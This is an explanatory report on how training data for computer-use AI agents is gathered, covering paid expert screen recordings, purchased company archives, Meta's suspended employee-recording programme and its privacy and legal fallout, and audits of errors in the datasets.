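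They found that the tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that also rely on computers had very few:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

This probably overstates the bias towards computing in screen recordings, because many of the 43 benchmarks test programming and don't involve a graphical interface. The results for individual benchmarks are more relevant. OSWorld and Mind2Web, which is a set of recorded demonstrations, each cover 30.4% of the work domains, which would be seven of O*NET's 23 job families. A domain counts as covered if a single task matches it, so even 30.4% is a generous figure.

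Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. People who collect demonstrations have similar incentives, because an annotator has to write a clear instruction and a reviewer has to be able to tell whether the recording fulfils it. The recorded tasks are probably skewed the same way, although a study of benchmarks can't confirm this.

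Architecture and engineering account for only 0.7% of the benchmark examples, a gap that *CAD 1000 Hours* partly fills. None of the datasets in the first table does the same for management or law.

### What is scarce

Outside computer-aided design, long recordings are rare and collections of them are small. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses 38 recorded work sessions that average about an hour of active computer use, roughly 180 times the length of a VideoCUA task. *UI-Mate* (2026) includes a test with human demonstrations of ten very long tasks, which need more than 200 actions each on average. *Work2Skill* (2026) has 350 human demonstrations, but they total 8.48 hours, an average of less than a minute and a half each.

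People at work also tend to have several unfinished jobs at once. Someone might start a report, answer a message about an invoice and return to the report. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* tests whether software can separate such jobs, but it uses artificial sequences made by interleaving parts of the 38 sessions. A dataset of separate tasks gives an agent no practice at resuming a task after an interruption.

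The datasets include some commercial software. AgentNet covers Microsoft Office, Photoshop, Tableau and Slack, and the design dataset covers mostly commercial products. In-house software is a bigger gap. Wang and colleagues selected applications and websites by popularity, which excludes programs that only one company uses.

Recordings of people working with colleagues are also hard to find. AgentNet and VideoCUA both cover messaging applications, so they can show an agent how to send a message. But deciding whom to ask, waiting for the answer and changing the plan when it arrives is a different skill, which a recording of one annotator doing a self-contained task is unlikely to show. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that benchmarks also largely lacked tasks that involve interacting with others.

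Clear instructions remove much of the need for judgement. An annotator told to "buy the Kindle version" of a named book has little to decide, but one told to "find a suitable textbook for the course" would have to weigh price, level and content. Two competent people might choose different books, so it would be harder for a reviewer to tell whether either had succeeded.

AgentNet's consent form prohibits annotators from recording private or sensitive information, and reviewers reject any task that contains it. These rules protect the annotators and anyone whose details might appear on their screens, but they also exclude ordinary work with patient records, payroll or client contracts. Annotators can use invented records instead, but these may not have the blank fields and contradictory entries that make the real work difficult. Wang and colleagues note that asking for consent also leaves out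 people who decline because of the privacy risks.

Some developers are trying to record more realistic work. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes demonstrations on personalised desktops, where annotators complete whole workflows that depend on a user's files, history and preferences. The collection also covers CAD tools and Blender, a 3D graphics program. The paper explains that this software requires specialist knowledge, which an agent would struggle to discover if its only feedback were whether each attempt succeeded.

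Some indirect evidence suggests that these gaps affect agents. Nayak and colleagues tested a model trained on AgentNet and measured how often it chose a position within 50 pixels of the person's. It did so 73.3% of the time in OnlyOffice's spreadsheet program, but only 3.6% of the time in Darktable, a photo editor. They suggest that the easier applications may resemble the model's training data more closely. But Darktable also has dense toolbars and unusual controls, which might be hard for the model even with more examples. The two results also rest on only 15 and 28 predictions, respectively.

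### Private collections

Companies that sell recordings advertise some of what the open datasets lack. Terac's *Computer-Use Workflows* offers screen recordings from more than 500 applications, including enterprise tools built for individual companies, averaging about 30 minutes each. Turing's *Creating 10,000+ Supervised GUI Tasks to Train General-Purpose Computer Agents* advertises tasks on Windows, macOS and Linux, each with a prompt, an action log and screenshots.

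Outsiders can't inspect these collections. Terac provides samples on request, and Turing requires a non-disclosure agreement first. A buyer can see from a sample what a good recording looks like, but can't confirm the size of the collection or tell how many recordings are near-duplicates. The gaps described above are therefore in the open data, and the leading developers may have filled some of them privately.

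AgentNet is only partly open. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 tasks, about 18,800 more than they released. Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, supplied the Ubuntu recordings and agreed to publish only about 5,000 of them.

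## Job listings and press reports: how firms buy recordings from skilled workers

AI developers rarely explain where their private recordings come from, but the companies that supply the recordings have to advertise for workers. The most detailed listings are from Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories.

### From the laboratory to the finished recording

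A laboratory gives a supplier a specification for the data it wants, such as narrated recordings of people using spreadsheets. The supplier recruits people who know the software, and they record the tasks. Reviewers then accept or reject each recording.

Little is public about the first step. Shao (2026) reports in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* that laboratories tell even their suppliers as little as possible, because a request for a particular kind of data could show competitors where a laboratory is trying to improve.

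Several companies can stand between the laboratory and the worker. The recruitment site hackajob advertised a Mercor project in *CAD Engineer* (2026), and Keystone Recruitment advertises work almost identical to Mercor's. Braintrust, a hiring platform, lists a job producing and checking computer-use trajectories for Turing, another supplier. Each intermediary presumably takes a share, so the laboratory pays more than the worker's hourly rate.

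Applying to Mercor takes 20 to 30 minutes and involves uploading a résumé, taking an interview with an AI system and submitting a form. The project that hackajob advertised starts with a pilot phase, in which reviewers look closely at each person's first submissions. Turing checks its own projects for irrelevant actions, inaccurate coordinates and vague prompts.

### What Mercor asks for

Mercor advertises the same job, "Data Collection Specialist", for different kinds of software. Three of its listings, *Office Suite Expert*, *Software Development Lead* (2026) and one for creative tools, offer these terms:

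| Software | Pay per hour | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Word, PowerPoint, Excel | $100 | Flexible |
| Visual Studio Code, Android Studio, Quartus, VMware | $65 | 20 or more hours a week |
| Blender, GIMP, Inkscape and eight others | $100 | 20 or more hours a week |

The Word job pays about 50% more than the Quartus job, even though far more people know Word than Quartus, a program for designing programmable chips. The rarity of the skill alone therefore doesn't explain the pay. Mercor may have needed office experts more urgently, or it may have changed its rates between listings. Only the developer listing has a date, 21 March 2026.

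Mercor calls all of this professional software, but the label fits the eleven creative tools only loosely. Eight are open-source programs like those in VideoCUA, and the other three are small utilities that come with every Mac, such as Font Book. None of the three listings covers the in-house business software that the open datasets lack.

The duties are identical in all three. Workers set up the screen as instructed, record it while explaining each step aloud, draw boxes around interface elements in screenshots, and use a custom capture tool.

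The narration can explain why the person took a step. A video shows that someone chose Paste Special in Excel, and the person's explanation can add that an ordinary paste would have copied the formulas too. A developer can transcribe the speech and use the timestamps to match it to individual steps. In AgentNet, a model instead wrote the reasoning afterwards, so it may not match the person's actual reasons. But narrating slows people down, and experts often can't explain actions that have become habits.

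The boxes provide data for grounding. A box shows an element's full extent rather than the single point that a click records, and workers can also label elements that nobody clicked. The boxes need to be precise because developers often use the centre of the box as the place to click. If a box around "Save" also includes the "Print" button beside it, the centre could fall between the two.

The staging instructions let the laboratory choose the first screen. For example, a worker might have to start from a document that already contains tracked changes, with the Review tab showing. The laboratory can then get examples of screens that would rarely come up by chance, collect several people's solutions from the same starting point, and later start an agent there. But the recordings leave out whatever an office worker would have done to reach that screen, such as finding the right version of the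 document.

Mercor doesn't specify what the custom capture tool records. The tool presumably logs clicks and keystrokes alongside the video, as AgentNet's does, and saves everyone's work in one format.

Workers also need a physical Mac on which they can create a fresh user profile. A new profile keeps personal files, bookmarks and notifications out of the recording and gives everyone similar default settings. The Mac requirement may stem from Apple's licence, which allows macOS to run only on Apple hardware and so makes macOS data harder to generate on ordinary cloud servers.

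In another version of the office listing, Mercor says that current datasets "lack the fidelity and expert grounding" to reflect professional use, and that it wants realistic, expert workflows. The working conditions make that realism harder to achieve. An accountant who would normally have a dozen files open at the end of the month while looking for a missing invoice instead works in an empty user profile and explains every click, as if teaching the software.

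### Other suppliers

Turing's projects are closer to scripted work. In one listing on its site, Turing asks people to record their screens while following detailed, step-by-step documentation, and to label or verify clicks and keystrokes when required. If the documentation specifies each click, an agent can learn from the recording what the screen looks like at each step, but the decisions come from whoever wrote the documentation.

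In another listing, titled "OSWorld GUI Data Annotator", Turing asks Ubuntu users to replay computer tasks, take screenshots and write each action in the style of PyAutoGUI, the command format AgentNet also uses. Mercor calls its project for CAD engineers "ScreenSpot Plus". Both names resemble those of public tests of computer-use agents. Training on tasks made to resemble a test could raise an agent's score on that test more than it improves the agent's other work. The names alone are not proof that this happened, and the ScreenSpot Plus data could be for a new test.

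Some suppliers record mistakes on purpose. Turing's *Evaluating Computer-Use Agents With 900+ Paired Tasks and Structured Failure Modes* describes recordings that pair a correct version of a task with one containing a planned error. Each recording has from 80 to more than 200 actions, making it several times longer than the average AgentNet task. Turing made the recordings to evaluate agents.

Pay is lower for simpler work. In *Web Browsing Evaluator*, the supplier micro1 offers $30 to $45 an hour to people who perform set actions in a browser and take screenshots of particular elements. At the other end of the market, Toloka's *Training data* advertises workflows that experts captured from "real teams and tooling", which sounds closer to ordinary work than anything in Mercor's listings. Universities also buy recordings; Sahara AI, for example, describes spending nearly a year collecting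 them for MIT on macOS, Windows and Ubuntu.

### What one recording might cost

The listings give hourly rates but no price per recording. A rough estimate is

$$\text{cost per accepted recording} = \frac{w \times t}{1 - r}$$

where *w* is the hourly rate, *t* is the working time per attempt in hours, and *r* is the share of attempts that reviewers reject. Dividing by 1 − *r* spreads the cost of the rejected attempts over the accepted ones. If reviewers reject one in five, the supplier pays for 1.25 attempts, on average, to get one usable recording.

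The hourly rates below are Mercor's. The 20% rejection rate and the 20-minute working time are assumptions. The other two working times are based on AgentNet and VideoCUA.

| Working time per attempt | Basis | Cost at $65 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | AgentNet's pace | $8 | $13 |
| 20 minutes | Assumed | $27 | $42 |
| 75 minutes | Midpoint of VideoCUA's 60 to 90 minutes | $102 | $156 |

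In these figures, working time affects the cost much more than the difference between Mercor's two rates does, though neither project paid these amounts. At $42 per task, recorders' pay for a collection with as many tasks as AgentNet's public release would be about $940,000.

The estimate leaves out the supplier's margin and, in the 20-minute case, the reviewers' pay, which could be substantial. For a project that records household chores for robotics, micro1's *Remote Household Data Specialist* tells workers to expect about two hours of review work per hour of approved data in the early stages. If the same ratio held for computer use, a ten-minute recording would need another 20 minutes of review. The formula also assumes that the supplier pays for rejected attempts. If it doesn't, the worker's nominal $100 an hour becomes $80.

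Listings are good evidence of what suppliers ask for and offer to pay, but they don't show how many recordings the suppliers collected or whether any model improved as a result. Mercor's total spending doesn't show the number of recordings either. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Mercor says it pays out more than $2 million a day, but that covers all its projects, and much of the work in this market consists of writing tasks and grading answers. At $42 each, 1% of that money would buy about 480 screen recordings a day and 10% would buy about 4,800, and the listings are compatible with either figure.

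### Recruitment and privacy in an open project

Wang and colleagues recruited more broadly for AgentNet, using students and crowd workers as well as annotation companies. Commercial suppliers tend to argue that this kind of recruitment isn't good enough. In *Powering the UI-Vision Benchmark with 10,000+ Desktop GUI Tasks*, Turing claims that crowdsourcing and generic data vendors couldn't have provided the precise actions and exhaustive labels its client needed. Turing has an obvious interest in saying so, and AgentNet was good enough to train the best open model of late 2025. But exhaustive labelling is a different job from recording a task, so Turing could be right about its client's project even though broader recruitment worked for AgentNet.

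Annotators for OpenCUA worked on their own computers, which probably makes their recordings more natural than those from a fresh profile. But a private message or a bank balance can appear on the screen.

The project therefore has annotators sign a consent form that forbids them to record private or sensitive information. Annotators look through each recording before it leaves their computer, and the project's reviewers reject any task in which such information still appears. The later checks matter because an annotator can't consent on behalf of a friend whose message pops up during a recording.

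Mercor doesn't mention consent or privacy in its listings, although its contracts may cover both. Terac promises signed consent from paid contributors and a check of every clip for personal information. It also promises no copyrighted on-screen content, probably meaning films, photographs and similar material, since many of the applications it records presumably have copyrighted icons and artwork.

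### Emails, chats and finished files

Laboratories also buy companies' old emails, chat logs and documents. These archives contain the results of work and people's messages about it, but they don't show anyone operating software.

Press reports sometimes blur the difference between recordings of computer use and ordinary company records. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), reported that Mercor had offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that had just announced its sale to HubSpot. The records included Slack chats, code history, shared files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder refused. To explain the appeal, 财联社 describes an IT fault that is documented in a support ticket, a chat between engineers, an email with the solution and a code change. It also mentions learning where an employee clicks when a program reports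 an error, but none of those records would show those clicks.

Archives are more useful for building environments where agents can practise, and suppliers are selling them well. Ooak, a Paris startup, pays between $50,000 and $1 million per deal for companies' correspondence and project files, according to Shao. It links scattered records, such as an inventory order and the evidence that the goods reached the warehouse, so that an agent can attempt the task and a program can check the outcome. Ooak estimates its annual revenue at more than $100 million by extrapolating from two months of sales. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's October article, describes a similar business at SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups shut down and has handled more than 150 data deals. Prices remain uncertain, and no company has released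 tests that compare training on such data with the alternatives. Ooak trains small models on some records to see whether the models' scores improve, but it uses the results to decide what to recommend to laboratories.

The largest known sale came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google bid $10 million for its corporate data in the bankruptcy. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million items from Microsoft Teams and 91 million files. Google's bid is less than half a cent per item. A model learns much less from a single email than from a narrated recording, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but the gap helps explain why a laboratory might want both.

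Consent is a harder problem with archives, because the people who wrote the messages didn't know that anyone would sell their writing. Ooak replaces names with consistent substitutes and lets the company that supplied the records approve their release, but this gives the decision to the employer. The union for Spirit's flight attendants objected to the sale and reached an agreement with Google on anonymising the data. A judge approved the sale in November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a bill in Washington state would prohibit such sales even when the seller has removed identifying details.

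### Are experts training their replacements?

Someone who records their own work for $100 an hour may be helping to automate it. The economist Daron Acemoglu and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, took different views of this in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, a CBS News *60 Minutes* report broadcast on 4 October 2026. Both were discussing expert AI training in general, which includes much more than screen recording.

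Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, argued that companies like Mercor employ few people compared with the number AI will replace. Token Runner quotes him as saying, "That's the whole point of automation." Foody said that AI was "changing human work", perhaps away from repetitive tasks, which he called a natural evolution. He said this earlier in the programme, so he wasn't replying directly to Acemoglu. His remark also doesn't address the number of jobs, which could fall even if people moved to more interesting work.

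How recordings are used gives some support to Acemoglu's argument. A supplier pays for a recording once, but a laboratory can use it to train a model that runs on any number of computers. An expert's pay for a few weeks of recording therefore need not reflect the value of the work the agent later does. However, most of the recorded tasks that outsiders can examine are short and self-contained, and even the best agents still fail most long tasks. An agent may therefore take over part of someone's job, such as formatting reports, without replacing them.

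The workers described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates who can't find jobs and people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Some earn $150 an hour or more, but the article calls the work precarious and the workers expendable. In September 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, mostly generalists, while planning to hire more specialists. Other professionals doubt that AI can take over the core of their work. *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) mentions a trial lawyer who practises her opening statements with an AI version of herself but is sure that AI will never deliver one to a jury.

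An expert who refuses the work on principle probably won't slow automation much, because the supplier can hire someone with similar skills. So it can make sense for each expert to take the money even if the profession would be better off if everyone refused. Freelancers can at least refuse, whereas Meta's employees in the United States initially could not when the company began recording their work computers in April 2026.

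## A workplace case: Meta's recording of its own employees

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told its staff on 21 April 2026 about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software for the work computers of employees in the United States. One of its AI researchers described it in an internal memo. The software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report that BusinessWorld republished.

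### Why Meta wanted the recordings

The researcher wrote that Meta's models still performed poorly at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Both tasks are awkward to learn from screenshots because a dropdown menu's options are hidden until someone opens it, and a shortcut often has no button on the screen. Shortcuts are also uncommon in the open data, with key combinations making up about 2% of AgentNet's actions.

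In a memo the day before, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had written that he wanted agents to do most of the work while employees supervised them. He also wanted the agents to learn from the moments when people felt the need to intervene. Such corrections would be useful because they start from screens the agent reached itself, including ones where it had gone wrong. Bosworth didn't explain how Meta would train these agents, but the company confirmed that MCI data would be one of the inputs.

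Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a company meeting that he preferred employees to contractors for the job because "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things." He argued that Meta's employees were significantly more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes the audio, which leaked in May.

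This argument fits poorly with the first memo's examples, because choosing from a dropdown menu takes no special intelligence. Skilled employees can teach an agent more about deciding what to do next, but the agent can learn that only if the recording includes what was on the screen. Yet Meta spokesman Dave Arnold told Reuters that the programme focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

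The scarcity and cost of data may have mattered too. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence team, previously ran the data supplier Scale AI. In 2024 he called a lack of data the biggest obstacle to many of the capabilities he wanted to build, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. If 1,000 employees each recorded one eight-hour day, Meta would have 8,000 hours, nearly eight times as much as *CAD 1000 Hours*. At the $100 an hour that Mercor offers, those hours would cost $800,000, whereas Meta was already paying its employees to do the work. But fewer than 8,000 hours would be useful, because many would show people reading or sitting in meetings.

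### Assurances and objections

Meta said it would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. It also said safeguards protected sensitive content, but it didn't specify which types of data it would exclude.

Employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health and financial information, especially since the software could observe them in Gmail. Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. He said the project had completed "the usual kind" of privacy review. When someone asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

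Employees then started a petition, which the Hacker News user reasonableklout shared in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petitioners demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data from employees, contract workers and interns to train AI. They believed the software would inevitably capture Social Security numbers and health information. They also complained that some executives had been able to opt out, and that nobody had produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. The complaint about the review doesn't necessarily contradict Bosworth, since Meta could have completed one without sharing it.

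The petitioners pointed out that Ireland's data protection regulator had fined Meta €91 million in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text. Keystroke logging brings a similar risk. The screen usually shows only dots when someone types a password, but the log can contain every character unless the software recognises password fields and skips them.

Many employees also feared that they were training their replacements. Meta's announced plan to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May made this fear worse. On 12 May, employees found flyers in several US offices calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Employees in Britain had meanwhile begun a drive to join a union.

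More than 1,600 people signed the petition in May, according to WIRED. Nearly 2,000 had signed by the time Meta suspended the programme, according to DIGIT. That is about 2.5% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs, though the share among the US employees whose computers Meta was recording may have been higher. Signatures are also a poor measure of how many people objected, because signing a public protest shortly before layoffs takes some courage.

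Later events partly supported the fear of replacement. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) describes a plan that would have eliminated thousands more jobs. Meta reportedly dropped it because the AI wasn't good enough.

### How much the software collected

In late May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI collected data from more than 200 applications and websites. The list included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor Visual Studio Code and Meta's internal assistant, Metamate, according to Neowin. Some employees complained that the software had used up a month's home internet quota within days.

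Those complaints suggest that MCI sent much more than a log of inputs. The invented spreadsheet recording described earlier had 415 events in 19 seconds. At that rate, and at about 70 bytes per event, eight hours of non-stop activity would produce only about 44 megabytes. If MCI used up someone's 50-gigabyte quota in five days, it would have been sending about 10 gigabytes a day, equivalent to a one-megabyte screenshot every three seconds for eight hours. The quota and the image size are assumptions, and a fault that uploaded the same files repeatedly could have the same effect. Meta declined to tell Reuters how much data it was collecting.

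One employee analysed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and other employees replicated the analysis. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, giving MCI access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and the times when a computer slept or woke. She also concluded that MCI stored this information unencrypted, making it less secure than it was in the original software. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't discuss the individual claims, and her post later disappeared. The replications make a careless mistake less likely, but people who analyse the same files in the same way can all make the same error.

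### The pause button and the suspension

In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote in a memo that employees could now pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption. He said his team had also reduced the drain on laptop batteries, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. He remained confident in the privacy protections Meta had introduced at launch.

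A pause button helps someone who is about to book a medical appointment, because they know in advance that something private will appear. It helps much less when someone opens a routine-looking message and finds that a colleague has written about a divorce, and the colleague can't pause the recipient's recording.

On Monday 22 June, a Meta engineer warned staff that anyone at the company had been able to access data from the programme. The exposure involved 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and querying large datasets. According to documents that WIRED saw, the tables contained private conversations, full prompts and transcriptions, and "people and performance data". Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

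WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that Meta suspended the programme the same day and told WIRED before it told its own employees. Bosworth acknowledged that the implementation had not met the standards in its privacy review. The petitioners had warned of unauthorised disclosure a month earlier, and the incident supported their concern, although there was no evidence that the data had left the company.

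A manager who writes a performance review on a recorded computer would put performance data on the screen as part of ordinary work, so its presence in the tables doesn't show that Meta broke its promise not to use the recordings to assess employees. But it does show how hard it is to limit what such a programme collects by limiting what the company intends to do with the recordings.

In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended, and no public sign of a restart had appeared by early December. The recording had lasted about two months. Nobody outside Meta has established whether the company trained a model on the data or whether the data improved one.

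### What ordinary work offers

Ordinary work could fill several of the gaps in the open datasets. This invented ten minutes in an office shows how:

| Time | What the employee does |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Opens a spreadsheet of advertising accounts and filters it by country |
| 10:04 | Reads a chat message from a colleague who can't find an invoice |
| 10:05 | Searches her email, opens the wrong invoice and searches again by supplier |
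| 10:08 | Sends the right invoice to the colleague |
| 10:09 | Returns to the spreadsheet, clears the filter and chooses another country |
| 10:12 | Leaves for a meeting with the spreadsheet still open |

The colleague actually needs the invoice, so the employee has to work out which one he means and where it might be. An annotator who invents a task usually knows the answer already. She also makes an unstaged mistake, notices that she has the wrong invoice, and changes her search. She then returns to an unfinished job after an interruption.

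The software and records are real too. MCI's list included Metamate, which an outside annotator couldn't use. Real inboxes also contain duplicates, missing attachments and misleading subject lines that a staged inbox may lack. The employee who analysed the log files thought Meta could use them to build "a complete behavioral model" of how someone does office work. In her view, the resulting agent could determine which menu to open, what to select and what to do next, rather than just click.

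However, recording can make the work less ordinary. If people follow Bosworth's advice about personal email and pause the software for sensitive tasks, the recordings will contain less of each. Some people may also work more carefully, or have difficult conversations by phone, because they know the software is running.

### What ordinary work lacks

The employee in the example never writes down her task, so the recording lacks the instruction that behaviour cloning requires. A developer could use another model to infer a likely instruction from her actions, but her reason for choosing another country may not appear on the screen.

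The start and end of each task are also unclear. The invoice search interrupts the spreadsheet work, so a developer who cut the recording into ten-minute pieces would get one trajectory with two unrelated goals. The spreadsheet task is unfinished, and she may complete it after lunch, or a colleague may complete it on another computer.

It is even harder to tell whether the task succeeded. The employee sent an invoice, but her colleague might reply an hour later that he needed the one for March, or tell her so in person. AgentNet's reviewers could compare a recording with its written instruction and reject mismatches. Nobody does this for ordinary work, and asking employees to label and check their own recordings would remove much of the cost advantage.

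Occasional snapshots may also miss dropdown menus, which are often open for only a moment. If the software took a snapshot every 30 seconds and a menu stayed open for two seconds, it would capture the open menu about 7% of the time. The rest of the time, the log would record where the employee clicked but have no picture of what was there. Complaints about internet use suggest that MCI may have taken snapshots much more often. Taking one just before each click would largely solve the problem.

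Meta could therefore use its recordings most easily for its more modest goal, teaching a model what happens when someone opens a menu or presses a shortcut. For that, the model needs only a few seconds of activity with matching screens, and it matters little why the person did it. To learn a whole job, the model needs data showing where tasks begin, what the person was trying to achieve and whether it worked. Zuckerberg's argument about learning from very capable people applies mainly to the second goal.

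### Notice in the United States, stronger limits in Europe

American law gives employees little protection against such recording. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to broadly inform their workers. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. These notice rules don't give employees a right to refuse the recording.

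California's privacy legislation, which the petitioners cited, goes further. It gives employees rights to find out what personal data a company holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and limit some uses. Meta told employees that it would "dissociate" MCI data from identifying information, so it couldn't look up or delete one person's records. Californian law exempts data that a company has properly de-identified, but a screenshot of an inbox usually shows the owner's name, so removing an employee number from the file wouldn't make it anonymous.

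The people who made the flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that lets most private-sector employees organise to improve their working conditions. The law protects their right to campaign together against the software, but it doesn't prohibit the software.

Meta didn't install MCI on its European employees' computers. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that recording employees this way would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data and sets stricter conditions for health information. Employees' consent rarely meets these requirements, because European regulators generally doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer.

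National employment law adds further limits. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as when an employer suspects a serious crime. If a German company has a works council, which employees elect to represent them, the employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Courts look at what the technology can do, so the employer would still need agreement even if it promised to use the recordings only for AI training.

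### Other people's information on the screen

Meta kept MCI off European computers, but it told employees outside the United States that the software would capture their emails and chats with any American colleague who had it switched on. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, argued that even this indirect collection could violate the GDPR. The law's principle of purpose limitation generally bars a company from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. In Sardeli's view, training an AI model on messages that people wrote to do their jobs is incompatible with the messages' original purpose.

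Meta told the Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". This may help Meta argue that it wasn't monitoring Europeans, which can affect whether the GDPR covers processing outside Europe. But where the GDPR applies, it covers personal data whether a company collects it deliberately or incidentally.

Business secrets raise a similar problem. Suppose a Meta employee opens a price list that a supplier sent under a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements usually let the recipient use the information only for a stated purpose, such as negotiating a contract, so copying the list into a training dataset could breach the agreement even if the employee agrees to be recorded. Recording only approved applications doesn't prevent this, because confidential documents arrive through some of them, such as Gmail.

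The rules in the United States may tighten. Stephens (2026) noted in *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* that lawmakers were pushing for new limits on how employers use software to monitor and manage workers at the time Meta suspended the programme.

### Other employers

Meta's programme is the clearest public example of an employer recording everyday computer use specifically to train AI. Many other employers log activity for different reasons, such as checking whether people are working. A count of keystrokes or active minutes may be enough for that, but training a computer-use agent requires a record of each action and the screen that prompted it. Such a detailed log could also be used to monitor productivity, which is why Meta's employees cared about the company's promise not to use it in performance assessments.

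Task mining is closer to what Meta did. Companies such as UiPath and Celonis sell software that records employees' clicks and screens to find repetitive processes that an employer could automate. The software usually produces a map of a process, such as the steps in approving an invoice, and people then decide what to automate. The same recordings could in principle train an agent, but an employer that buys task-mining software isn't necessarily using it for that.

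Two programmes at xAI show how easily these categories get mixed up. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told the tutors who train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, a work-tracking program. That was productivity monitoring, even though the tutors' job was to train AI. Business Insider also reported that xAI had asked employees to film their faces so that Grok could learn to interpret expressions. Those recordings were for AI training, but they didn't capture how employees used computers.

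Platformer expects other companies to follow Meta, and some may already have done so unnoticed. The public knows about MCI largely because employees leaked memos and internal posts, so the lack of similar reports about other companies is only weak evidence that none of them are doing it.

Meta's experience may be a poor guide to how employees elsewhere would react. The company was cutting a tenth of its workforce as it introduced the software, and initially refused to let people opt out. A voluntary programme with extra pay might meet much less resistance. Sensitive information would still be a problem, and could be a worse one in a hospital or a law firm, where patients' or clients' details are on screen for much of the day and few employees would know how to inspect the log files.

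## Data audits: errors and missing information in recordings

Recordings of ordinary work come without a written instruction or a check that the task succeeded. Commissioned recordings usually have both, but they still contain errors, which the checks don't always cover.

Wang and colleagues grade AgentNet tasks from rejected to excellent by how clear the goal is, how much variety the task adds and how complex it is. These criteria mostly describe the task, not how well the annotator carried it out. A task that involves comparing sales figures across a spreadsheet and a web dashboard could get a high grade even if the annotator clicked the wrong column.

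Wang and colleagues describe the grades but don't report how many tasks received each one. They count 24,095 accepted uploads before verification and released 22,625 tasks, so the last checks may have removed about 6%. That isn't an error rate, because reviewers also reject tasks that show private information, and the 24,095 already excludes uploads the project had turned down.

### Error rates in published audits

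The most detailed audits concern AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of about 15,000 tasks that people demonstrated on Android phones. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of it is flawed. They ran three strong agents and collected the tasks that all three failed, since such tasks are more likely to be faulty. A language model then diagnosed each failure and proposed a correction, and human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals. These are examples of the faults they found:

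| Fault | Task | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | Get inspiration from one artist's literature artwork on DeviantArt | The instruction doesn't explain how to find the work, and the recorded answer is just to tap the search section |
| Several valid actions | Look for a venison goulash recipe | The recorded answer is to type text, but tapping the search bar first is also right |
| Wrong answer | Find literature art in the Artsy app | The results are already on the screen, but the recorded answer is to swipe left |

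Leung and colleagues report wrong answers in 37.6% of samples, unclear instructions in 24.1% and several valid actions in 8.1%. These figures add up to about 70%, so they can't be shares of the whole dataset if only 30% of it is flawed. They are probably shares of the tasks that all three agents failed.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts AndroidControl's error rate at roughly 20%. It counts only wrong action types and positions, so its estimate is compatible with Leung and colleagues' 30%. The 30% figure could be too low, because Leung and colleagues would have missed any recorded mistake that an agent happened to repeat. It could also be too high, because a language model asked to explain a failure may attribute it to the data too readily.

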